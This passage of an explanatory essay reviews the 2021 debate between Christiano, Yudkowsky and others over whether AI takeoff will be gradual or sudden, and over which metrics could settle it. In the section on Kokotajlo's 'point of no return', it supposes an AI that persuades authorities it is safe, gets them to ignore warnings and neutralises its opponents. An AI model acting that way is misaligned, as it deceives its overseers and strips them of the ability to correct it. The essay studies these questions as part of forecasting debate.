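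The threshold could thus be predicted from one curve but not seen on another that used the same measurements. Someone who tracked only the piles' useful power, as economists track output, would have seen nothing of interest before or after the threshold, because Chicago Pile-1 produced about half a watt on its first run. To know what to plot, Fermi's group needed a theory that identified k and predicted what would happen when it reached 1. They could also approach the threshold one layer at a time and stop whenever they liked.

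Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had an equivalent for AI in 2021, and researchers tried to estimate the strength of the feedback only later. Christiano came close to asking for one towards the end of the first night, when he asked whether curves of AI performance against model size would look distinctive as a system approached what Yudkowsky called the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked in reply whether the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had made such curves jump, and Christiano thought they had not jumped much. Yudkowsky then said it would hardly contradict his view if the decisive technology at first made little difference on existing tasks and improved much faster on others that few people were measuring.

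## The shell-game objection and arguments from incredulity, autumn 2021

Yudkowsky suggested at the end of that night that the decisive technology may at first make little difference on existing tasks. If that is possible, no smooth curve on an existing task counts against his view. He had a similar complaint about Christiano, who could point to smooth curves for computing power and test scores but was forecasting AI's effect on the world.

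Both complaints are that someone defends a claim on one quantity and applies it to another, so that no outcome counts against it. This complaint can be called the shell-game objection, after the street swindle in which the pea is never under the shell the player picks. A speaker may do this in good faith, because "progress" can mean so many quantities that it is possible to move from one to another without noticing.

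The dispute continued through the autumn with more participants. Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published a transcript of their discussion between 23 September and 2 October, which contains most of the arguments on both sides.

### From smooth benchmarks to smooth impact

More computing power lowers a model's error rate, and a lower error rate raises its benchmark scores. Better scores may or may not make the model useful to a customer or an army. Researchers have plenty of data on the early steps, but Christiano's forecast is about the last step, usefulness. A smooth curve for computing power supports his forecast only if each later step is smooth too.

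Christiano partly accepted this on 28 September. He wrote that perhaps progress is always somewhat uneven, and he calls it "pretty smooth" while Yudkowsky calls it "pretty lumpy". Their disagreement would then be about what the unevenness leads to. Yudkowsky would expect a fast takeoff, and Christiano only uneven gains on the metrics people follow. If so, another decade of benchmark results might not show who is right, because both would expect the same results.

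The quantity can shift easily, as it did in a question Christiano raised the same day. He asked whether GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would "foom" if engineers spent five person-years on it. Yudkowsky could not tell which answer each of them was supposed to give. Christiano's answer was yes, but much more slowly than humans had. He later explained that he was imagining vast computing power running for billions of years, on hardware that others maintained. Since 2008 "foom" had meant very rapid self-improvement, but Christiano was using it for self-improvement at any speed.

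His claim becomes precise once it includes a time. A week earlier he had suggested asking how long any given AI would need to foom, and guessed that this time might halve every year. At that rate, a system that needs a billion years would come thirty years before one that needs a single year, and a system that needs two years would come thirteen years before one that needs two hours. Yudkowsky doubted that the last two systems had to be even two years apart. They disagreed about one quantity, though nobody knew how to measure it for existing AI systems.

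### Steve Jobs and the coin

Yudkowsky also tried to show that gradualist reasoning fails in cases people can already check. Apple co-founder Steve Jobs could offer a successor almost unlimited money and status, yet according to Yudkowsky he found nobody with 90% of his taste in design. Another successful founder had told Yudkowsky that he would pay $100 million for someone who could do 80% of what he did. As a third case, Yudkowsky cited his own years of writing essays. He had believed that if the world had produced one person like him, it must contain many near-equivalents who needed only some concentrated hints, but he judged that the effort had largely failed.

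From these cases he drew what he called the "Sparse World Hypothesis". He argued that skills start to build on each other only once a person has passed many thresholds at once, as exceptional people have, so even among eight billion people few come close to the best. He thought gradualism should work better for people than for AI projects, since people are far more numerous and very alike in design. He also predicted that Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, would come up with a reason why the example didn't count.

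When Ngo asked for a source for the Jobs example, Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of what an acquaintance had told him, and Ngo remarked that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Christiano mainly answered that the example was irrelevant to his claim. He had said that most technologies, and machine learning in particular, improve gradually on metrics that people care about or track, which is a separate matter from how much individuals differ in talent. He expected progress in a field to resemble that field's past, and he thought Yudkowsky must expect nearly the same, because otherwise every uneventful year in batteries, solar panels and microscopes would astonish him.

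Yudkowsky replied that he did not understand the rule for deciding where gradualism applies. He wrote that a sceptic might compare it to "The coin always comes up heads on Heady occasions", where some obscure intuition picks out the Heady occasions partly by checking how the coin landed. Such a rule has a perfect record with any coin. If a fair coin gives 50 heads in 100 tosses, the rule's defender can say that the other 50 tosses were not Heady. Listing the Heady tosses beforehand would make the rule testable.

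Shulman came closest to supplying a list. He proposed measuring the gaps in each class of cases and basing the forecast on the data. Abilities roughly follow a bell curve or a similar distribution, so few people are at the top, and large markets turn small differences in ability into large differences in income. Far fewer people have several top talents at once. If a job needs someone in the top thousandth on each of two unrelated traits, the world has about 8,000 candidates. With three such traits it has about eight, and with four it probably has none. Real traits are somewhat correlated, which raises these numbers, but ordinary statistics can still explain why Jobs was hard to replace.

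Shulman said the same kind of data suggest that leaders in technology are usually months to a few years ahead of followers. He sorts the cases without first looking at the outcome, which answers the charge about the coin reasonably well for people and companies. But his method doesn't determine which class the decisive AI belongs to. Yudkowsky grouped it with natural selection and the human mind, and he admitted that this class is too small and too varied for statistics.

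### Shah's effort condition

"Metrics people care about" still allows the coin trick, because after a metric jumps, one can always decide that few people cared about it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, offered a stricter version in a comment on another of the transcripts, though he said Christiano might not share it. Shah expects a metric to grow fairly continuously if people put a lot of effort into improving it and that effort itself follows a steady trend. The more effort they put in, the more he trusts the trend line. The reasoning is that when many people have searched for improvements, they have already found the easy ones.

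To apply this to AI, Shah also needs the premise that people will be working hard on powerful AI well before anyone can build the decisive system. He based this premise on what AI researchers were already trying to do. Someone could accept his rule about effort and still expect a sudden takeoff from a neglected line of research.

Shah's version fails whenever a metric jumps even though people had been working hard and steadily to improve it. Another commenter suggested Sputnik as an example, which he understood to be a large jump in how far a rocket could deliver a payload, at a time when governments cared intensely about that. A commenter also said he would bet on a sudden jump in how long laboratory mice can live, because he believes the main diseases of ageing share a single cause. These are the right kind of test because anyone can measure range or lifespan, and budgets give at least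 a rough idea of the effort.

The condition also exempts jumps in neglected fields and jumps that follow a surge of spending. Whether a field is neglected depends on where someone draws its boundary. As one reader pointed out, startups regularly succeed where much larger companies have failed, and a defender of the rule can reply each time that the startup was working on something nobody else had tried. So the forecaster has to specify the field as well as the metric before the result is known.

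### EfficientZero

In November, a two-day argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky about a new program, EfficientZero, showed how much depends on the boundary. EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. It built on MuZero, a DeepMind program, and its average score was about 2.7 times the previous best for so little practice. Yudkowsky thought the result, if real, falsified Christiano's view of modern AI at the point where it mattered most.

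He also thought the ratio of scores was not very informative. He wanted to know how many frames an earlier program would have needed to play equally well, and Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that a version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames.

Christiano estimated that the two preceding years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, an average of 1.5 doublings a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain would take sixteen months, so EfficientZero was about four months ahead of the trend. Christiano suspected that the true gain was larger. If it was tenfold, EfficientZero was about fourteen months ahead, still far less than the ten years he had settled on for AlphaGo.

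He also thought the field was uncrowded. MuZero had not held the record on this benchmark, and a simple combination of its search method with an academic rival's better prediction method should have beaten both. He would have been surprised only if DeepMind had already made a comparable effort and failed. In that case he might have given a new project of similar size a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

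Ngo objected that DeepMind did care about Atari games and about learning from little data. He was describing a field in which a well-funded lab had worked for years, whereas Christiano was describing a two-year-old benchmark for learning from two hours of play, which he doubted DeepMind found interesting. EfficientZero counts somewhat against Shah's rule under Ngo's description, but the rule hardly applies to it under Christiano's. Neither man had chosen a description in advance, so the episode is at most weak evidence against the gradual view.

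Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view had to "defy or excuse" the result. He added that if two years of neglect could excuse this jump, the research that leads to the decisive AI might also have been neglected for two years. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected every field close to transformative AI to be more crowded than language modelling was in 2021, and at least a thousand times more crowded than this Atari contest. A single counterexample near that level would seriously challenge his view. He also said he would be "actually for real surprised" if the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work. This position is easier to prove wrong than "technologies usually improve gradually", and it answers much of the shell-game objection to his view.

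### Surprises nobody had predicted

The sudden view is open to the same objection. Yudkowsky said that Christiano's essay persuaded the sort of people who had been unprepared for AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. But he had not predicted that such advances would come when they did. He acknowledged that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the place where a trend would break, and that a description of the transformer would not have led him to expect much of it.

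Christiano had offered to bet on almost any quantity, and he was exasperated that Yudkowsky kept answering that he too would extend the trend line for the next few years. Christiano argued that if two methods give the same answers to every question before takeoff, neither can have a better record. Yudkowsky replied that he claimed to know very little about the years before the end. By his account, when he said that something might happen in 2022, he was only expressing ignorance in response to people who felt sure it would not.

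How much AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol surprised forecasters is uncertain, and depends on when they made their forecasts. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning, and that he hadn't disagreed. A reader found that the day before the first game, the probability was 65% on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, a similar site. Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind. In 2014, Bostrom had written that at the current rate Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo's win was therefore a big surprise to someone forecasting in 2014, but at most a mild one to someone forecasting in March 2016, after it had already beaten the European champion.

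A forecaster who wants credit for predicting surprises also has to accept losses when nothing surprising happens. Christiano made this point about EfficientZero. He gave such events perhaps a 10% chance, so Yudkowsky could not gain much by citing one unless he could explain how he gave them a higher probability without losing in the 90% of cases where nothing surprising happens.

Suppose each of ten unrelated benchmarks has a 10% chance of a large jump next year under the gradual view and a 30% chance under the sudden view.

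| Benchmarks that jump | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 12 to 1 for the gradual view |
| One | 3.2 to 1 for the gradual view |
| Two | 1.2 to 1 for the sudden view |
| Three | 4.6 to 1 for the sudden view |

A single jump favours the sudden view by 3 to 1, but including the nine benchmarks that stayed quiet that year shifts the evidence to about 3 to 1 for the gradual view. Someone who remembers only AlphaGo and GPT-3 leaves out the quiet benchmarks. The calculation requires a number from Yudkowsky, which he had not given.

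Yudkowsky did not count every event as evidence for his own view. When Ngo asked how strongly GPT-3's abilities favoured Christiano's view, Yudkowsky called them some evidence for that of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, whose view he considered close to Christiano's. He therefore used GPT-3 as evidence for both sides. Its abilities surprised people, which he held against gradualists, but its makers had built it mostly by enlarging an earlier model, as a gradualist would expect. Whether GPT-3 favours the sudden view depends on whether the two sides meant to predict what a model could do or how it would be built.

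### What could justify "bonkers"

In September Christiano had called the rival model "crazy" and "bonkers", and Yudkowsky accused him of arguing from ignorance. A closely related fault is the argument from incredulity, in which someone rejects a claim because it seems unbelievable, without showing what rules it out. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, took up the accusation and asked what kind of argument could make "bonkers" a reasonable verdict.

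Bensinger began with what he thought everyone accepted, that history is more like a well-designed game, in which players advance by small steps, than a game full of cheat codes that make the first user invincible. But he argued that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, when humans did. It is therefore reasonable to dismiss the idea that a coffee startup will take over the world, but much less reasonable to dismiss it for a machine with general intelligence. The machine would arrive in a world that already has science and governments, which might stop it, but he didn't think this made the idea absurd.

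He would accept "bonkers" from someone with a detailed model of intelligence who could explain why systems like GPT-3 were on the only short path to powerful AI. He could also understand someone who gave Yudkowsky's scenario 25% and thought 90% was bonkers. But he could not follow the step from "AI research is fairly efficient" to a probability of 5%. He argued that the discovery of an unknown fact of physics can cause unexpected changes even in a perfectly efficient market.

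Shah thought a general regularity might carry more weight than that. Suppose that in a great many fields, new discoveries hardly ever have a large immediate impact. One could conclude that the fields are unrelated and the pattern is no evidence about AI, or one could suspect an unidentified common cause and expect it to apply to AI as well. Bensinger granted that the second response was valid but doubted that it was strong enough to justify "bonkers".

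### The superbomb of 1800

Bensinger tested the idea on an imaginary case. In 1800 an alien announces that wholly new physics will one day let people build bombs that can destroy a city. The question is how likely the first such bomb is to ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. Bensinger thought the history of boats and buildings had almost no bearing on the answer, because the bomb's power depends on the new physics. Until someone investigates that physics, a confident answer either way is a mistake.

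Shah's answer was about 5%, because he supposed that one in twenty comparable technologies had made a sudden jump of the relevant kind. Details about the bomb could then change that starting figure. "Wholly new physics" should raise it, because nobody would expect anything special from the first conventional bomb to demolish a football stadium. Shah started at about 5% for AI too, but saw no detail that should move him far. He did not see why a human brain was a different kind of thing from an ordinary neural network.

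To defend starting from a base rate, he imagined a random sentence generator producing the claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows only that Alice is a real person in the United States with a home can give this a probability below 10% and bet on it at ten to one. Their only evidence is that many other people have no such skeleton. Learning that Alice loves Halloween should raise the probability a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot.

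This is a good answer to the charge of incredulity, because a low starting probability is not an argument from ignorance if the person holding it can say where it came from and what would change it. But a low starting probability is a much weaker claim than "bonkers". A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence ten times as likely on the sudden view as on the gradual view would raise it to 34%, close to Christiano's own figure for a fast takeoff. Raising it to 90% would take evidence 171 times as likely. So Shah's reasoning implies that anyone as confident as Yudkowsky needs very strong evidence, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff absurd.

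Bensinger replied that the human example was strong evidence of this kind. He compared worrying about the base rate for all technologies to going to a bookshop and fearing that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. If you know you are building something like a new human, he argued, you can learn almost nothing from the first steam engine or the first telescope. Ngo thought this undervalued history, which also shows how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often they exaggerate how much new inventions differ from old ones. Bensinger was not persuaded, because he thought neither fact would help anyone calculate the power of a bomb.

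One reader argued that people in 1800 could have ruled out the worst case, because meteors and volcanoes had released enormous energies without setting off a chain reaction. Another replied that those events would look the same in a universe where any nuclear explosion ignites the air. When the question became practical in the 1940s, physicists on the Manhattan Project settled it by calculation.

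A third reader argued that the Sun could have persuaded a sceptic to abandon the base rate for explosives decades before anyone could build the bomb, and before anyone understood nuclear energy. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated how long the Sun could have shone on the energy of its own contraction, and the result was far shorter than the age geologists gave the Earth. If both the calculation and the geology were sound, the Sun had to have some unknown and much stronger source of energy. The reader noted that the sudden view has no equivalent evidence, because no calculation shows that enlarging the kind of system researchers already have could not produce the human mind.

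Shah and Bensinger ended up nearly agreeing on the logic. Shah accepted that the history of technology is not much use if the decisive AI involves something like new physics, but he guessed that it doesn't. Nate Soares, the head of Bensinger's institute, described the same split in terms of aeroplanes. In his account, Christiano thought AI had already had its Wright Flyer in AlexNet, a neural network that made a breakthrough in recognising images in 2012, and that what remained was like the long, hard work of developing commercial aviation. Yudkowsky thought the field still lacked large insights and that progress would be fast once someone had them.

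### Every startup has a story

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worried that Bensinger's reasoning would apply too widely. If Karnofsky gave a sudden jump more than a 5% chance because it "depends on facts about some physical domain", he did not see how to avoid doing the same for countless startups' promises to transform their industries. Those promises also sound plausible on their own terms and depend on facts he doesn't know. He mentioned Peter Thiel, a very successful investor who has backed many companies with grand plans for the physical world. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to achieving its original vision, though some had made money from something far less exciting.

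One can turn this worry into a test of calibration. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unrelated startups a 5% chance of doing what it promises. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so if they all fail, 5% was almost certainly too high on average. With 20 startups the chance is 36%, so their all failing would be only weak evidence that 5% was too high. Nobody in the discussion had such a count, and Karnofsky was going by his impression of one investor's portfolio.

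Even a complete count would give only the average for startups, and a person might have good reasons to think general intelligence is an exception, as Karnofsky himself said. When he tried to imitate Bensinger's view, he could offer only "General intelligence is different", and he wanted a rule that would allow that exception but exclude the startups. He did think he had good reasons to single out AI for the separate claim that it might take over the world.

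Soares noticed that this mirrored the argument over Steve Jobs. Yudkowsky and Bensinger could not use gradualism without making bad predictions about Jobs. Christiano and Karnofsky had the same problem with startups when they allowed for undiscovered secrets. Each pair was applying the other side's rule to cases the other side would have left out.

### Counting the jumps

Shah's figure of one in twenty was only a supposition, but a commenter on the transcript that Christiano and colleagues published posted an actual count. He took 50 technologies, a sample he thought was random enough, and judged whether each one's history contained a discontinuity and, if so, how large it was. His judgments come to these totals.

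| Discontinuity? | Big | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Maybe | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| No or probably not | | | | 18 |

Twelve of the 50 have a big discontinuity, counting the doubtful case of the transistor. They range from nuclear weapons and spaceflight to the petroleum industry. That is 24%, nearly five times Shah's starting figure. With a sample of this size, chance alone would allow a true rate from about 14% to 37%. The judgments are probably a larger source of error, since one person made them without stating a definition of "big".

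AI Impacts had studied some of these technologies more carefully and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, as Christiano did for AlphaGo. The result still depends on which earlier trend one assumes. Suppose a metric doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The average over the first three years is 2.33 doublings a year, so the fourth year's gain is worth 3.4 years of progress at that rate and puts the metric 2.4 years ahead. If one instead assumes that the number of doublings itself doubles every year, the fourth year fits the trend and there is no discontinuity.

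The commenter had listed radio as a big discontinuity, while Shah, relying on AI Impacts, saw very fast progress through frequent innovations. But AI Impacts had fitted a steeper kind of curve, and Shah conceded that he would not have chosen it before seeing the data. A gradualist who is free to choose the curve afterwards can make many jumps look gradual, which is the shell-game objection in statistical form.

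Shah went through all twelve cases, warning that he knew little about most of them. He thought nuclear weapons and spaceflight were real jumps, although both had taken a huge effort. Rockets sounded to him like another jump, and he thought aluminium was probably one too. He also counted printing, but suspected that few people had been trying to improve the process. When the printing press arrived, Europe was producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year, which took some 25,000 person-years of copying, and he presumed that far less labour went into finding a better method.

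He set the other cases aside for various reasons. Powered flight and PCR, a technique for copying DNA, went from impossible to possible in fields where few people had been trying. Petroleum use rose quickly, but he asked whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel had jumped with it. Radar improved quickly because wartime governments spent heavily on it. He assumed hardly anyone had tried to speed up car production before it jumped. The type of transistor on the list was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Another reader cited figures from the economist William Nordhaus showing that computations per dollar kept improving at about the same rate when that transistor appeared.

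Counting only the five cases that Shah accepted at least tentatively lowers the rate from 24% to 10%, or to 8% without printing. Some of his exclusions are convincing, especially those where he names a better metric. Others are guesses about past effort that he made after he knew there had been a jump. In a fairer test, one person would estimate the effort in each field without knowing its history, and another person would look for the jumps.

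Shah was willing to accept 24% as the chance that a field has a big discontinuity at some point, but he gave four reasons for going much lower for AI. The sudden view needs a jump around human-level ability, not just anywhere in the field's history. If there is a 24% chance of one jump, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere on the curve, then a 5% chance of a jump in the critical stretch means that stretch covers about a fifth of the curve. AI is also an old field in which many people are working hard, so he expected the easy discoveries to be gone.

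His third reason was that nobody could point to anything likely to cause the jump. He thought people could have seen nuclear weapons and spaceflight coming from the physics, though he wondered whether this was hindsight. He considered this reason the main point of disagreement, because Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks do.

The last reason was the size of the jump. Going straight from bombs that can't destroy a city to one that destroys the Earth would be a far larger jump than most of those on the list, and so would going from a world much like today's to one where everyone suddenly dies. Shah added that AI matters more than most technologies, so an ordinary jump in some underlying trend might have an extraordinary effect. He therefore gave a higher probability to smaller breaks, such as world output doubling in one year before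 it has doubled in four, which would falsify Christiano's prediction.

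## The search for metrics both sides would accept, 2020–2022

Shah, like Christiano, used the growth of world output to describe a sudden takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had already argued that forecasters should stop doing this. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he granted that Christiano's scenario was plausible, but he thought output was only loosely connected to the event that matters most.

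### The point of no return

Kokotajlo calls this event the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before an AI controls anything important. For example, a company might finish training a dangerous system, and the system might then help persuade the authorities that it was safe.

He argued that faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from better AI, but from different abilities and after different delays. Suppose AI that could automate much of the economy arrives in 2030, but companies need five years to build enough factories and robots for growth to rise visibly. Suppose also that AI that can outmanoeuvre its human opponents arrives in 2033 and needs six months to do so. The point of no return comes in mid-2033, well over a year before growth picks up in 2035, even though the economically useful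 AI came first, as Christiano predicts.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect such gaps. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to cost less than they do, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI adviser. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market, so it would add nothing to economic output. An AI might also only need to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people warning about it, which could be much quicker than transforming an economy.

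Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. World output was still on its old trend and did not clearly accelerate until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before growth does. But Europeans conquered with ships and guns, while steam engines and factories later raised growth, so the example is weaker evidence about a single technology that could do both. He called the analogy far from perfect and took seriously an objection Christiano raised.

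As an alternative, he proposed judging takeoff by five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- smaller AI failures give people warnings they can learn from;
- the relevant AI systems differ from one another, and are not all copies of one model;
- many people are alarmed about the risk;
- progress is spread across many projects;
- the world is already changing in strange and rapid ways.

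The more fully these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff. Kokotajlo described two scenarios in which this definition and Christiano's criterion disagree. In one, companies take years to deploy their inventions, so growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. By then, weaker AI has been making large profits and alarming the public for years. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. The AI quickly neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's criterion classes the first scenario as fast and the second as slow, although people had far more warning in the first.

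Kokotajlo's conditions are closer to what people want to know but much harder to score. He accepted this, arguing that it is better to work on making the right definition precise than to use a precise definition of the wrong thing. That is reasonable for someone studying takeoff, but less helpful to two people who don't trust each other's judgement, because they could look up world output but would need a referee to decide whether the world had become strange enough. Yudkowsky also doubted that visible danger would lead to a sensible response. He pointed out that during the Covid pandemic, American drug regulators had kept working at a leisurely pace and rich countries were not rushing to build more vaccine factories.

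Kokotajlo later discussed the argument with Christiano, who was not persuaded. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies would develop AI products much faster than past products. Companies could deploy each version widely in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. This narrows the disagreement to how long AI takes to go from invention to use, which people can observe for each new generation.

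People who agree about world output can still draw different conclusions from it. In 2021 Kokotajlo noted that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, the gradual view implied that output would double over 2025–2028 and again during 2029. He saw no sign that this was about to happen, and mainly concluded that takeoff would be fast. By his account, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, mainly concluded from the same observation that powerful AI was more than ten years away.

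### What to put on the vertical axis

Christiano offered several other metrics in the September 2021 chat, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published that November. His argument about the crossover point needed a rate of AI progress, and Yudkowsky had asked what the vertical axis would be on a graph of that progress. Yudkowsky admitted feeling that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but if a sceptic asked what exactly had been faster, he could only answer "I dunno".

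Christiano first suggested measuring the computing power needed for a fixed result. Researchers choose a task and a standard of performance, then record how much computation each year's best method needs to reach it. If the requirement falls from 100 units to 50 in a year, efficiency has doubled, and doublings can be compared across very different tasks. Yudkowsky had doubted that this was relevant, with good reason given his view. The method works only where an earlier system could already reach the standard with enough computation, and he expected the decisive system to do things that no earlier system could do at all.

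Two months later, though, Yudkowsky asked for a very similar measure when he and Christiano agreed to compare EfficientZero with earlier Atari programs by the amount of play each needed to reach the same score. Shah thought the measure reasonable but noisy, because Atari programs often stop improving however long they train. If the older program levels off below the newer one's score, it never reaches that score, and the ratio between the two amounts of play is undefined. Both men were therefore willing to measure a single advance by the resources needed for a fixed result, but Yudkowsky did not accept this as a measure of AI progress as a whole.

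Christiano next suggested holding spending fixed and measuring how fast the quality of the results improved. Yudkowsky wondered what either measure would show for Go during the AlphaGo years. Christiano predicted that the results would be "completely fine", but said he deserved little credit because he partly knew the history. Yudkowsky said he had no particular bad result in mind, so he had no forecast at stake either.

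Each kind of work also needs its own scale for quality. If AI becomes ten times better at translation and no better at robotics, the measure of overall progress depends on how much weight each gets. Christiano suggested that combining tasks into a measure people care about might be the hard part, and Yudkowsky partly agreed.

Revenue solves the weighting problem by using what customers pay as the weights. Yudkowsky had already objected that regulators could keep a powerful system from earning anything. He also pointed out that competition makes a company's earnings a poor measure of its product's value. If several companies sell equally good coding assistants, prices fall, and a better assistant may benefit programmers without raising anyone's income. Christiano saw that revenue would also put Yudkowsky at a disadvantage, because programmers adopt new tools gradually and revenue might rise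 smoothly even if the tools' abilities jumped.

Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on a bet about the income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Neither would be surprised if the income stagnated. Christiano would win if it grew as a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky would win if it looked "jumpier". Yudkowsky asked how they would quantify that, and they found no answer that night.

Christiano also predicted that AI investment would grow enormously. He estimated that the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions before takeoff. This prediction was more promising as a test because Yudkowsky said such a boom sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He doubted that AI companies could get past enough regulation to earn the profits that would justify the investment. But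 Yudkowsky wanted a prediction they could check sooner. He also observed that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared with little effect on housing or steel production. Even trillions in investment would not refute the sudden view, since he thought the decisive prototype might come from a poorly funded part of the field.

World output was the closest Christiano and Yudkowsky came to a shared metric. Christiano proposed betting that there would be a year of 10% growth before the end of the world, which he thought very likely. He put current growth at 3–4% a year, while Yudkowsky recalled about 5% and wanted to exclude a rebound after a pandemic. Yudkowsky said that growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, although his own model didn't rule it out. But only Christiano could win the bet, because Yudkowsky could not collect until the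 world ended, and they had no rule for giving him credit while the economy kept growing at its usual rate.

Readers of the transcript argued about another possible metric, how well a language model predicts the next word in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Matthew Barnett had plotted this score for successive models, and GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend. Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3 was important because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, not because of its score. He challenged Barnett to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 how large a model would have to be for that ability to appear. Barnett answered that he had claimed only that the score was predictable. Yudkowsky sided with Gwern, arguing that knowing a score will improve smoothly is of little use to someone who can't say which abilities will come with it.

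### AlphaGo against time and against spending

Both men kept returning to Go, which has a long record of measured performance. Christiano had estimated that AlphaGo's successors put Go programs about ten years ahead of their earlier trend. That figure depends on how a program's strength is measured and what it is plotted against.

He first measured strength in stones, the extra pieces that a weaker player may place on the board as a handicap. Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, and one of those stones came from greater computing power during play. That put it close to the trend. Later versions gained about eight more stones, which put them far ahead of it.

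Yudkowsky worried that someone could look back and pick whichever unit made the past seem predictable, and he asked what progress in chess would look like in pawns. Christiano replied that his "stone" was just a name for 230 Elo rating points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. The date answered the hindsight objection, since nobody in 2014 could have chosen the scale to make AlphaGo look ordinary. But when he did the calculation directly in Elo, he raised his estimate of the jump from about six years to about ten. He also conceded that he had understated how much of it came before the match with Lee Sedol.

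Elo becomes unreliable at the top of the scale. It puts the odds that one player beats another at 10^(d/400), where d is the difference in their ratings. A lead of 200 points gives odds of about 3 to 1, which a few dozen games can roughly confirm. The 3,200 points between the strongest program and the best of 2012 correspond to odds of 100 million to 1. Nobody can check that by playing matches, so people have to estimate the gap by adding up many smaller ones, whose errors also add up. Yudkowsky wondered whether ratings among a few programs far above human level still measured the same thing. Christiano called Elo "extremely problematic" in that range.

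The choice of horizontal axis matters even more. In the invented example below, every doubling of research spending adds 200 Elo points. Spending doubles each year until a large laboratory enters the field in year 5.

| Year | Spending (year 1 = 1) | Strength (Elo) | Gain in the year | Gain per doubling of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2,200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 4 | 2,400 | 200 | 200 |
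| 4 | 8 | 2,600 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 512 | 3,800 | 1,200 | 200 |

Strength makes six years of progress in year 5, but it follows a straight line throughout when plotted against spending on a logarithmic scale. Christiano thought the history of Go looked roughly like this, because the work had passed from individual programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He said an accurate prediction would require knowing exactly how strength relates to spending, but he gave no figures for spending, so the smooth curve remained a conjecture.

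Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that the curve was smooth, but pointed out that Christiano still needed to claim that everyone would already be spending as much as they could in order to rule out the same thing for powerful AI. Christiano agreed that this was a separate prediction. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion in total on the relevant research to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

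A graph of progress against spending helps forecasters only if they can see the spending in advance. If a sudden investment explains a sudden improvement, the improvement is just as sudden for people trying to prepare. There was some notice for Go, since people knew by late 2015 that Google and Facebook were investing heavily in the game.

### What the records of AlphaGo forecasts show

One reader noted that a significant part of Yudkowsky's argument relied on AlphaGo having been surprising. Yudkowsky remembered forecasts giving it a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, but the recorded forecasts were about 65%. One way to compare these is the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of log₂(1/p) points for assigning probability p to an outcome that happens. The penalty is 2.3 points for a 20% forecast and 0.6 for a 65% forecast, so by this measure the error Yudkowsky remembered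 was almost four times as large as the recorded one.

Metaculus had also asked whether a program would beat a top human Go player at any time in 2016. Forecasters put the probability at about 30% until January, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, and at about 90% afterwards. The 90% is compatible with the lower figure for the March match, because AlphaGo could have lost to Lee Sedol and still beaten a top player later in the year. The early 30% does not show that forecasters saw the breakthrough coming unaided, because DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had already hinted at one.

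On 27 January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time might remain before powerful AI. He did not think the same of Deep Blue's victory at chess or of self-driving cars. The post confirms that the announcement impressed him at the time, but it isn't a prediction because he wrote it afterwards. Someone working from memory could honestly quote 20%, 30%, 65% or 90% as what people had expected of AlphaGo. Readers need the wording of each question and the date of each answer to tell which of these figures bears on the dispute.

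### A standing bet and a published forecast

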